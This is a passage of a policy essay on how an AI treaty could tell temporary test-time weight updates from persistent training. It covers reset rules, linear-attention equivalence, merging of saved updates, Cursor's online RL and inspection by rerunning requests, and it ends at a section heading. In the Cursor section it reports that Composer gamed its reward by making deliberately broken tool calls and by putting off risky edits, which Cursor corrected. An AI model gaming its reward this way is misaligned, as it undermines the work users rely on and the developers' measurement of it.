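QueST, a method in which a model trains on practice problems it has written, keeps its adapter for one question. The end-to-end method of Tandon and colleagues would suit a whole chatbot session, because the model keeps learning from the text it writes and could carry its changed weights through to the last message. Customers of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building commercial AI applications, can tune Gemini models with LoRA, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The resulting adapter can serve one customer for months. Cursor goes furthest, updating its Tab model several times a day and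 giving every later user the result.

Suppose a treaty required operators to return to the base weights after each request, after each session or every 24 hours, and counted any change that lasted longer as training. It would treat these systems as follows:

| How long the change lasts | Example | Reset at each request | Reset at each session | Reset every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen tokens | Decaying fast weights | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
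| One request | QueST | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| One session of an hour | End-to-end test-time training in a chat | Caught | Exempt | Exempt |
| One session of three months | The same method in a long-running agent | Caught | Exempt | Caught |
| One customer's account | A tuned Gemini adapter | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| All users | Cursor's Tab model | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The three rules disagree only about sessions, and the choice between them matters when a session stays open for a long time. A coding agent that works on one project for 90 days, processing 5 million tokens a day and taking one gradient step per thousand tokens, would end up 450,000 steps from its base weights. On a 70-billion-weight model, a single pass over those tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the MIRI draft's thresholds. A rule that required a reset only at the end of the session would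 never apply if the session never closed. The sample clause would count the work as training after the first day because of its 24-hour limit. Even without that limit, it would do so during the fifth day, when the agent would reach the ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The treaty would also need a rule for timing an adapter that the system reloads at each visit. Suppose the lawyer's assistant trains an adapter during an hour-long visit every Monday, and the operator saves it to disk between visits, when no chip holds the changed weights. If the count restarted at each loading, it would never pass one hour. If it included only the time the adapter was in use, it would take about six months to pass 24 hours. To cover the adapter in its first week, the treaty would have to count from the first gradient step until the operator deletes the last copy.

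For products that are updated often, the rule has to measure the time since the last return to base weights, rather than the life of each version. Each version of Cursor's Tab model may serve users for only a few hours, so no version would last a day. But if each version starts from the one before, the system never returns to its base weights.

### A training step that is also attention

Timing rules depend on inspectors knowing which numbers are weights. With the simplest form of test-time training, they would not know, because one gradient step on a small model gives exactly the same output as linear attention, a variant of the transformer's attention that needs less compute.

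Test-time training can treat each token's key and value, the pair that attention stores for it, as a training example for a small inner model, which in the simplest case is a matrix W that should turn the key into the value. For pair i, the loss is

ℓᵢ(W) = ½‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

and its gradient is (Wkᵢ − vᵢ)kᵢᵀ. If W starts at zero, the gradient is −vᵢkᵢᵀ. One step against the combined gradient of all the pairs, with learning rate η, gives

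W = η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

When a later token sends a query q, the inner model returns

Wq = η Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

The right-hand side is linear attention. It compares the query with each key, multiplies each value by the strength of the match and adds up the results. The learning rate only scales the total.

A small example has two key-value pairs, k₁ = (1, 0) with v₁ = 3 and k₂ = (0, 1) with v₂ = 5, and a learning rate of 1. The training step produces W = 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5). For the query (1, 1), the trained model returns 3 + 5 = 8. Attention returns the same value, because the query's dot product with each key is 1 and 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8.

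Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proved the general result in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* and confirmed it in a language model, where the two versions made equally good predictions. They also proved that ordinary attention, which uses a softmax step to turn match scores into proportions, is a kind of test-time learner. This learner has no weight matrix and instead keeps its training examples, which are the keys and values in the cache.

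Engineers used fast-changing weights as a form of memory long before anyone proposed to regulate training. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the idea of input-dependent weights to work by von der Malsburg in 1981. Hinton and Plaut studied networks with two sets of weights and two learning rates in 1987, and in the early 1990s Schmidhuber built systems in which a slow network learned to program the weights of a fast one. The 2021 paper showed that attention without the softmax is one of those systems.

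The word "parameters" in the MIRI definition does not help, because researchers use it in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues train a matrix W but say that, for the purposes of ordinary training, it is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". *Nested Learning*, a Google paper by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), argues that a model has more parameters than people usually count, including the running state of recurrent networks and the momentum in an optimiser. An operator who followed the narrower usage could say that the system in the example optimises no parameters, while the wider usage would mean that most models with a memory are training all the time.

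The equivalence also does not mean that an update is harmless or short-lived. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) rewrites an ordinarily trained linear layer in the same way, as attention over the inputs and error signals from its whole training history. Permanent training and temporary memory can therefore have the same mathematical form. They differ in where the examples came from and how long the operator keeps the result.

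### Where the equivalence stops

The inner model matches linear attention exactly only if it is linear, starts at zero and takes every gradient at its starting weights. Suppose the second key overlaps with the first, with k₂ = (1, 1), and everything else stays the same. One combined step gives W = (3, 0) + (5, 5) = (8, 5), and the query (1, 1) returns 13, as in linear attention. If the model instead updates after each pair, the first step gives W = (3, 0). This already predicts 3 for the second key, so the error is only 2. The second step then gives W = (3, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2), and the query returns 7.

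The sequential model's later updates build on what it has already learned, and this seems to matter in practice. In the 2024 experiments, taking a step every 16 tokens instead of one combined step improved a small language model more than any other change, cutting its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 14.05 to 12.35.

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) showed that the sequential version still has the form of attention if the values are allowed to change. In the example, the model behaves as if the second value were 2 instead of 5, since 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The paper extended the result to inner models with several layers and to updates with momentum. In these cases, each token's effective key and value depend on all the updates before it, so the keys and values no longer form a fixed list. The proof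 requires the inner model's last layer to be linear and to add no constant. It does not cover methods such as that of Tandon and colleagues, which train on the model's final predictions instead of on keys and values.

Liu and colleagues also question whether these updates count as learning. They retrained language models from scratch with every temporary update reversed, so that each step made the inner model fit its examples worse. These models reached a perplexity of 16.19, better than the normal version's 16.43. When the researchers reduced a published method to plain linear attention, perplexity rose only to 16.80, although an intermediate version reached 15.93. The 2024 experiments found a much larger gap, from 15.23 for linear attention to 11.99 for a version with sequential updates and several other refinements. The models and texts were different, so it is unclear how much the additions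 to linear attention help.

If negotiators counted an update as training once its size depends on earlier updates, which is where the equivalence stops being exact, the definition would cover too much. Schlag and colleagues built the same error-correcting step into a form of attention so that a model could overwrite outdated associations. Many later architectures that most engineers would describe as frozen at inference also use it.

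The same calculation can also run with or without token-by-token weight updates. Liu and colleagues found that if a system updates only the last layer of its inner model, and does not rescale the weights after each step, the chain of updates becomes a sum that a chip can compute in parallel. This made the layer up to four times as fast. A program that computes the sum would produce the same outputs as one that updates weights token by token, but a treaty whose only test was whether a program updates weights would treat them differently.

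### Moving temporary knowledge into lasting weights

Some researchers design systems so that temporary updates can become persistent. New information enters fast-changing weights and gradually reaches slower ones. Neuroscientists call this process consolidation when it happens in the brain, and Behrouz and colleagues describe two stages of it. The brain stabilises fragile new memories soon after learning, then later, mostly during sleep, replays them and moves them into longer-term storage.

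Behrouz and colleagues rank the parts of a model by how often they change. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every token, and the MLP layers never change after training. Their Hope architecture uses a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes. The fastest blocks adapt and forget quickly, and the slowest hold information that should last. According to a blog post on the work, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, each block accumulates a training signal over a stretch of text and applies it in one update at the end.

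Suppose the fastest block updates every 1,000 tokens, the middle one every 32,000 and the slowest every million. The lawyer's 200,000-token contract would update the fastest block 200 times, the middle one 6 times and the slowest not at all, but it would supply a fifth of the signal for the slowest block's next update. If the operator restored the weights after each session but kept that accumulated signal, five lawyers with contracts of the same length would together cause a permanent change. A persistence rule would therefore have to cover the accumulated signals as well as the weights.

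The blog post describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, trained it on another 15 billion tokens, and then had it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model lost most of its ability in the first language after learning the second, while a version with three memory levels scored close to a model that had learned only one language. The post also reports that a fine-tuned Hope model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy at 10 million tokens on a test that required combining facts scattered through very long texts. Standard attention still did better on short recall tasks.

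These results concern forgetting within one stream of material, but a public service receives unrelated streams from millions of people. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The roboticist Chris Paxton thought the method was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

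On a trillion-weight model, 15 billion tokens of preparatory training would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, this training would need approval but would fall just below the threshold for the post-training ban.

Behrouz and colleagues deliberately left out the sleep-like stage, although they consider it at least as important as the quick one. A developer could build that stage as a separate phase, in which the model stops serving requests and trains its long-term weights on recent text. A treaty could classify this design more easily than gradual consolidation, because the phase would have a beginning and an end, and its changes to the base weights would plainly be persistent. If the 100-million-query service trained this way each night on 1 per cent of the day's text, it would use about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a night on the 70-billion-weight model. It would cross the Monitored Threshold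 on the third night and the post-training limit on the 24th. In gradual consolidation, knowledge passes into the slow weights while the model answers, and no single event marks the change.

### Three tests of persistence

Since neither the type of number nor the type of calculation settles the matter, a treaty needs a test of what happens to an update afterwards. Three candidates are available:

- **Time.** An update is persistent if more than 24 hours pass between its first gradient step and the deletion of the last copy.
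- **Who is affected.** An update is persistent if the changed weights answer anyone other than the person whose input changed them.
- **Dependence.** An update is persistent if an answer in one session would have been different had an earlier session's input been different.

Suppose that in the small example the first pair, k₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = 3, came from the lawyer, and the second, k₂ = (1, 1) and v₂ = 5, came from a student who used the system next and then asked the query (1, 1). Without a reset, the student's answer depends on the lawyer's value. The student gets 7, but would have got 6 if the lawyer's value had been 4. With a reset, the student gets 10 in both cases, so nothing from the lawyer's session has persisted.

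The tests agree about ordinary cases and part ways on the awkward ones:

| Case | Time | Who is affected | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueST adapter, deleted after the answer | Temporary | Temporary | Temporary |
| Very large training run in one session, deleted the same day | Temporary | Temporary | Temporary |
| Conversation open for three months | Persistent | Temporary | Temporary |
| One user's adapter, reloaded at each visit | Persistent | Temporary | Persistent |
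| One user's adapter, rebuilt from saved text at each visit | Temporary | Temporary | Persistent |
| Shared fast weights that decay but never reset | Persistent | Persistent | Persistent |
| Cursor's Tab model | Persistent | Persistent | Persistent |
| Frozen chatbot that reads notes from earlier sessions | Temporary | Temporary | Persistent |

All three tests miss the very large run, which is why the sample clause has a ceiling on computation as well.

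The time test classifies the three-month conversation correctly but not the rebuilt adapter. If an operator saved the lawyer's past documents and trained a new adapter on them at the start of every visit, each adapter would last an hour, but the assistant would know as much as if the operator had kept the first one. This would be feasible, because one pass over a million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the 70-billion-weight model, or seven minutes on an H100, and the clause's ceiling would allow about 24 million tokens. The time test also wrongly counts decaying fast weights as persistent, even though a token's influence has almost vanished after 90 more tokens.

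The who-is-affected test addresses the worry that learning will spread between users, as when one customer's bad habits reach everyone else. It is the weakest of the three as a test of capability. If a laboratory trained a model for a year and used it only for its own research, nobody else would be affected and the result would count as temporary, even though this is the kind of development a treaty would most need to detect.

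The test also depends on who counts as one user. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that private copies of a model will probably belong to large organisations, because chips serve a model efficiently only when they process many requests against the same weights. For one large model, he puts the most efficient number at more than 2,400 requests at once. If personal learning changed all the weights, an individual with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computation per request. Small adapters would avoid most of this extra computation, since each takes about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. But where learning needs full copies, the typical "user" would be a company with thousands of employees, whose inputs would all shape one model.

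Dependence is the best of the three definitions. It covers reloaded and rebuilt adapters, slow consolidation and leftover optimiser state, and it applies whether engineers call the stored numbers weights or memory. It needs a tolerance, because decaying fast weights keep some trace, however faint, of every earlier input. It is too broad, because notes and saved chats also make later answers depend on earlier sessions. One example is Claude's memory of its users, which Transformer describes as a separate database of information from chats.

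A treaty on training could exclude notes by counting only dependence that passes through numbers the system has optimised. But linear attention is again a difficulty. If a chatbot saved its attention state overnight so that the lawyer could resume the conversation, the file might hold the matrix (3, 5), which is also the result of a training step. Exempting such files would probably do little harm where the inner model is a single matrix. Schlag and colleagues note that a linear memory can hold only as many fully separate associations as its keys have dimensions, after which new entries blur old ones. A matrix with 4,096-dimensional keys would hold at most 4,096. Inner models with several layers have no such simple limit, so the exemption should not cover them.

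Dependence would change condition (a) of the sample clause. The operator would have to start from declared base weights and also train only on text that the user supplies during the current session, not on anything the operator saved from an earlier one. The lawyer could still paste in last month's contract, because the text would then be part of the new session's input, as it would be with a frozen model.

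## What can survive after an update is discarded?

When the operator reloads the base weights after the lawyer's session, the changed weights disappear from the running system, but their content may survive in a saved copy, in their difference from the base weights, in the inputs and settings that produced them, or in the answers the adapted model gave. Negotiators who wanted a persistence rule would have to decide which of these an operator may keep.

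### Four forms of the same update

The most obvious thing that can survive is a full copy of the updated weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the copy is a 140-gigabyte file, and loading it restores the lawyer's version of the model exactly.

Because the operator still has the base weights, saving the change in each weight is enough to preserve the update. This difference, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, is called a task vector, a term used in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026). Adding it to the base weights restores the adapted model, apart from small rounding errors. An adapter is already such a difference. A rank-32 adapter for the 70-billion-weight model might hold 170 million numbers and take up about 340 megabytes. Leftover optimiser state can also survive, and it records the direction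 in which the session was changing the weights.

Anyone who has the base weights, the contract and the settings (the learning rate, the number of steps, the order of the text and any random choices) can recompute a discarded update. In SEAL, the system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model is given a new passage and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training text and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. A standard fine-tuning procedure then turns the self-edit into a weight change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also has the model supply the data and settings and a fixed procedure apply them. A self-edit may be only a few paragraphs long, but it contains everything specific to the update. For a 10,000-token document, the stored text and settings would take up about 50 kilobytes, and rebuilding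 the update would take the 17 seconds on one H100 estimated earlier.

Some methods can rebuild a discarded update with very little computation. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) train a hypernetwork in advance. This second neural network generates an adapter for the main model from the user's question alone, in a single pass and without gradients. An operator who deleted every adapter but kept the questions and the hypernetwork could produce the adapters again.

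A developer can train another model on the adapted model's answers, although those answers do not reveal its weights. The SEAL experiments suggest how much one model can learn from text that another has written. Zweiger and colleagues tested how well a model with 7 billion weights could answer questions about short passages without having them in its prompt. The untrained model answered 32.7 per cent correctly, and training on the passages themselves raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Adding statements that GPT-4.1 had inferred from each passage to the training text raised the score to 46.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe related methods that turn the reasoning a model writes while working on a problem, which operators normally discard, into small, lasting memories.

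Inputs, settings and answers are ordinary business records. A law firm, for example, wants to keep its past conversations, and a provider needs them to handle complaints and find faults. Changed weights and weight differences have far fewer uses, nearly all of which involve running the adapted model again or building on it.

### What a thousand saved updates add up to

If an operator keeps the weight differences from many sessions and wants to use them to make a better model, the simplest method is to average the differences and add the result to the base weights.

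In a simple example, a model has a single weight, w, that starts at 0. The model predicts the lawyer's text best at w = 2, so its loss on that text is ½(w − 2)². It predicts the student's text best at w = 4, so its loss on that text is ½(w − 4)². The gradients are w − 2 and w − 4, which are −2 and −4 at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the lawyer's copy to 0.2 and the student's copy to 0.4. The average of the two updates is 0.3.

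Ordinary training on both texts together would use the mean of the two losses, whose gradient is w − 3. At 0 the gradient is −3, so one step moves the weight to 0.3, exactly where the average put it. The same holds for any number of sessions n and any model, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

(1/n) Σ [−η∇ℓᵢ(W₀)] = −η∇[(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ](W₀)

The left side is the average of n saved updates, each taken in one step from the same base weights W₀. The right side is one step of ordinary training on all n texts at once, called a large-batch step.

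Merging a thousand saved updates therefore gives one better step, not a thousand steps, because the quirks of individual texts partly cancel out. Random error falls with the square root of the number of texts, so a thousand texts reduce it by a factor of about 32. But the merged model's weight has moved only to 0.3, while the best weight for the lawyer and the student together is 3. If the model had instead trained on the two texts in turn, with each step starting where the last one ended, its weight would have come within 0.06 of 3 after about 60 steps.

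The operator could try to move the weight further by multiplying the average. In this example, ten times the average moves the weight to exactly 3, but only because both losses curve in the same way everywhere. In a real network, the gradient is reliable only near the weights where the system computed it, so a large multiplier overshoots. If the operator added up a thousand updates, half like the lawyer's and half like the student's, the weight would go to 300.

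A large service would waste a lot of data by merging updates from separate sessions. A hundred million queries of 10,000 tokens in a day contain a trillion tokens. If each session took one step from the same base weights, merging the day's updates would yield one step. Horoi and colleagues used 2 million tokens per step to train a model with a billion weights. At that rate, a trillion tokens would supply 500,000 sequential steps.

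To take a second useful step, the operator has to load the merged result into the model and collect new updates from there. Write-back means loading saved updates into the weights that serve users, or that continue training, from then on. Starting from 0.3, the lawyer's text gives an update of 0.17 and the student's gives 0.37, so the second round moves the weight by the average, 0.27, to 0.57. Ten rounds bring it to 1.95. The differences saved in the first round cannot replace the new updates, because they were right only for a weight of 0.

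Saved texts do not go out of date in this way. An operator who kept the contract and the student's question could compute their gradients at 0.3, then at 0.57, and so on for any number of steps, without either user coming back. Ordinary business records are therefore more useful for building up a model than the changed weights a rule would make the operator delete. But using the records takes new computation, which would count as training under both a persistence rule and the MIRI draft.

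### When each session takes many steps

The averaging result depends on each session taking a single step, but most methods take more. Sun and colleagues took ten steps per image, and Ouyang and colleagues ran query-only updates with 32 steps per prompt.

If the lawyer's copy and the student's copy each take ten steps before the operator merges them, they reach 1.30 and 2.61, which average to 1.95. Ten steps of joint training would go equally far, so the merged model keeps the benefit of ten steps, although the copies took 20 in total. Adding more users with similar texts would make those ten steps more reliable but would not take the merged model further.

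Even this is optimistic, because the two losses have the same shape. Suppose instead that the student's loss is four times as steep, 2(w − 4)². The best joint weight is then 3.6, and ten steps of joint training reach 3.40. Trained separately for ten steps, the copies reach 1.30 and 3.98, which average 2.64. Further separate training cannot close the gap to 3.6, since the copies settle at 2 and 4, which average 3. After the first step, the copies compute their gradients at different weights, and they move further apart.

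Researchers have studied this drift because they want to train one model on groups of chips with poor connections between them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, gave each group its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each copy trained alone for 500 steps. The groups then averaged their changes, applied them to a shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and all started again from the result. The main experiment had eight groups, a model with 150 million weights and 128 rounds. These are its scores for perplexity, where lower is better:

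| Method | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 16.23 |
| One copy, batches 8 times as large | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, merged every 500 steps | 8× | 15.02 |
| One copy, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 14.72 |

The extra computation helped most when used for sequential steps, less when used to train copies for 500 steps each and merge them, and least when used for larger batches, which are the practical equivalent of averaging one-step updates. Merging the copies needed 128 write-backs.

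Adding groups soon stopped helping. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 groups and 14.96 with 64, which used four times as much computation. Merging less often raised perplexity slightly, by 2.9 per cent when the groups merged every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

DiLoCo merges many times, but an operator with a store of saved updates might merge only once. *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned copies of a model on separate data and compared a single merge at the end with many merges along the way, keeping the total amount of local training equal. Small models did worse with one merge. Large pre-trained models, particularly those with over a billion weights, did about as well with one merge as with many, and a Llama model with 13 billion weights did slightly better with one.

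They explain this with a bound on the gap between the two procedures. The bound grows with how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move, how far fine-tuning moves the weights relative to their size, how many steps each copy takes, and how many copies there are. In large pre-trained models the gradient changes slowly and fine-tuning moves the weights very little, so the copies stay close together. *lo-fi* (2022) had reported something similar for language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. A few machines that never communicated during fine-tuning and averaged their models once performed nearly as well as machines that communicated at every step.

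This makes the averaging result less reassuring. If sessions are long, one merge might give most of the benefit of a proper fine-tuning run. The number of copies still matters, though, and none of these experiments merged close to a hundred million. Horoi and colleagues trained a model with 178 million weights from scratch using up to 128 copies, while holding total computation fixed. With 128 copies, DiLoCo's final loss was 16.5 per cent higher than that of standard training, in which the chips share gradients at every step. Their own method, IsoLoCo, evens out the merged update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it, which reduced the gap to 9.7 per cent. They also note that interference between merged models grows with the number of models and the length of their separate training. Their largest model had a billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models,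 but they show that better merging can close part of the gap.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing the case that would matter for a treaty. They combined the updates their hypernetwork wrote for one set of questions, and the result also helped on other questions from the same field. Temporary updates for separate queries can therefore contain something reusable. But the hypernetwork had already learned how to adapt the model from about 1.3 million training examples, and it saw only the questions, not the answers, when it wrote these updates. The combined adapter probably held general adjustments for a type of problem, learned in that earlier training, more than anything new from the users.

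### Systems that keep what they learn

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day, is a commercial example of accumulation. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions. In a simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when a user rejects one, and 0 when it makes no suggestion. Its average reward is therefore positive only for suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

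The training method gives a correct gradient only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor must release the new version and see how users respond before updating it again. In 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day, however many million requests arrive.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version, which Cursor releases only if it shows no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say they need large batches to see progress, as one would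 expect if each reliable step requires many interactions. In a test on live users, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor still makes larger improvements in named releases. It built Composer 2.5 from the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and attributes the gains to more training, harder practice environments and new learning methods.

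Cursor improves Tab without temporary weight updates. It learns from records of the model's suggestions and users' responses, the kind of records any software company might keep. If a treaty required operators to delete changed weights after every session, Cursor would have nothing to delete, and Tab could keep improving a dozen times a day.

Write-back also spreads mistakes to every user. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor corrected both by changing how it scored the model.

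In SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write better self-edits. The model then correctly answered 47.0 per cent of questions about a single new passage, and 43.8 per cent when it learned 200 passages in one training run. The researchers also applied self-edits one after another, without resetting the weights between them, and retested the model on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated, but did not collapse.

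Training on the 200 passages without self-edits left the model at 32.2 per cent, slightly below its starting score. An operator who trained a model directly on users' documents and kept the updates might therefore store very few facts that the model could recall later. The documents would be more useful for training if a model first rewrote them.

*STABLE* (2025) attributes SEAL's forgetting to accepting edits without checking them, and adds a test for each edit that blocks or shrinks harmful ones. Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in large models. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers it less of a problem than before, because large models have more capacity and developers can use adapters or mix in older data. She adds that adapters, as currently used, are mostly a single step and do not accumulate. Transformer reports some evidence that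 larger language models may forget more.

### What a rule can sensibly forbid

The sample clause already requires operators to delete changed weights, adapters and optimiser state when a session ends. A persistence rule can reasonably extend this to saved weight differences, except those inspectors need for their checks, and operators would lose little by complying. Deletion would matter most after long sessions, when the saved differences may contain many steps of progress that an operator could merge without repeating the work.

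The sample clause reasonably leaves inputs, settings and answers alone, but as long as those records exist, deleting the weights cannot guarantee that an update is permanently gone.

Write-back may therefore be the better thing to regulate. Saved copies, saved differences, stored contracts and stored answers do not undermine the treaty's purpose while on disk, because they make a model more capable for later users only when someone loads their content into weights that are then used for serving or training. A treaty could allow operators to change a model's declared base weights only through a declared write-back, and count the computation behind each write-back as training.

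The treaty would have to count the computation that produced the updates as well as the merging, which is very cheap. Averaging a hundred million adapters of 170 million numbers each takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ additions, roughly as much as one user's update on a 10,000-token document. Producing those adapters took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sample clause could gain a sentence such as this one, which again comes from no existing draft:

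> If an operator loads changed weights from an exempt session, or anything computed from them, into weights that remain in use after that session, all optimisation in that session counts as training.

Under this wording, a service that merged a full day's updates would exceed the MIRI draft's absolute limit. That would be harsh if each session took only one step, because the operator would gain just one step of training. But judging by the DiLoCo experiments with 16 and 64 copies, the operator could get nearly the same result by merging a small sample of the sessions. Merging fewer than 600,000 sessions would keep the service below the Monitored Threshold.

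A cap on the number of write-backs would not be enough. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that one merge of long sessions can match many merges, so a developer limited to four write-backs a year might still make large gains with each. The rule also has to cover weights that only the developer uses. Otherwise a developer could leave its public model unchanged while adding every user's updates to an unreleased one.

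Reloading one customer's adapter on the next visit is also a write-back, but a much smaller one. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* distinguishes updating one user's weights from pooling many users' versions into the main model, and suggests that pooling may be technically harder. Pooling also matters more for a treaty, because it can combine the computation from millions of sessions in one set of weights.

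Regulating write-back would give inspectors a natural point for testing, and Cursor already runs its own tests then. Inspectors could not keep up with 12 to 16 rounds a day, and Chan notes that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. A treaty could limit large general-purpose models to one write-back every few months, in line with the essay's preference for monthly or quarterly inspections over a single check before release. Companies would resist the delay. The essay predicts that developers who learn from use will pull further ahead and may subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions.

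Write-back is easiest to regulate when it is a separate event, as it is at Cursor. Gradual consolidation has no such event, so a treaty would have to treat systems that use it as continuously writing back and count all their updates.

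## Could an inspector confirm that updates were discarded?

An operator that promises to discard its temporary updates is claiming that every request starts from the declared base weights and that no copy of the changed weights survives. Inspectors can test the first claim by rerunning a sample of requests, because updates left over from an earlier session would change later answers. The second claim is much harder to test, because a saved copy that nobody loads doesn't affect any answer.

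### Repeating a request

Inspectors need a way to recognise the base weights without holding a copy. They can use a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, which is a short number, typically 32 bytes, that a standard function computes from a file of any size. If one weight in 70 billion changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An operator can therefore commit to a 140-gigabyte model by giving inspectors its 32-byte fingerprint, from which they can learn nothing useful about the weights.

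Recomputation would then take four steps:

1. Before the service opens, the operator hands over fingerprints of the base weights, the software and the update procedure.
2. While the service runs, the operator logs each request's input, output and random seeds, and immediately gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each record so that it cannot alter the record later.
3. The inspectors choose requests at random from records the operator has already committed to.
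4. On a computer they trust, they load the base weights, check the fingerprint, repeat the request and compare the result with the log.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a company that fears intruders on its own servers. The proposal assumes a trustworthy log, which a company can ensure for itself. A treaty inspector cannot assume the log is trustworthy, because the operator under inspection writes it.

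*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way round this, using network taps attached to the cables to hash and timestamp all the traffic in and out of a data centre. Inspectors could later require the operator to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on taps and random samples, and would examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection, so that the lawyer's contract does not leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls for a data centre that both governments trust to rerun declared work, and describes this as "a tall order".

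To rerun a frozen model, an inspector needs the text, the weights and the seed used to pick each word. If the answer involved gradient steps, the inspector also needs the learning rate, the number of steps, the order in which the system read the text, the starting optimiser state and every random choice used in the update. Query-only updates, for example, train on 32 randomly chosen spans of text, so the log must include the seed used to choose them. In QueST the model writes its own practice problems, so the inspector has to check those as well as the answer. The scientific-discovery method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues trains on 25,600 attempts per problem, and the inspector would have to check all of them to reproduce the final weights.

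A rerun detects a missing reset because the declared inputs no longer reproduce the logged answer. In the earlier example with two key-value pairs, the student's query returned 10 if the system had reset after the lawyer's session and 7 if it had not. An inspector who starts from the base weights gets 10, so a logged answer of 7 shows that it depended on an undeclared input. This applies the dependence test of persistence to a sample of requests.

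### Why honest reruns disagree

Running the same request twice can give different results, even if the operator is honest, because computers round. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same happens with the second. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling.

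The differences are tiny, but they can change a word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

Their own method tolerates these differences. The provider and the verifier share the random seed that picks each token, so the main remaining source of honest disagreement is rounding, and over 98 per cent of tokens match. Where a token differs, the verifier measures how much lower it scores the provider's token than the one it would have picked itself. A large gap suggests a different model or different settings rather than rounding.

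Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the declared version almost perfectly. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip, the smallest deviations became hard to detect on one of the three models, until the researchers changed how they combined the scores. A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect the 4-bit model from two tokens, but the provider has to save those records.

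The basic method costs the provider nothing. The verifier can check a finished answer in one pass, which is three to five times faster per token than generating it. Even regenerating the text would cost only a few dollars per million tokens.

These experiments used frozen models with one wrong setting, and none carried an update from one session to the next. An update kept from a single short session might change the answers less than 8-bit storage does, in which case the test would misclassify it as rounding. Updates kept from many sessions should be easier to detect, and they matter more for capability. The method gives the least assurance about very small changes with important effects, such as one that weakens a safeguard.

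### Exact reruns of gradient steps

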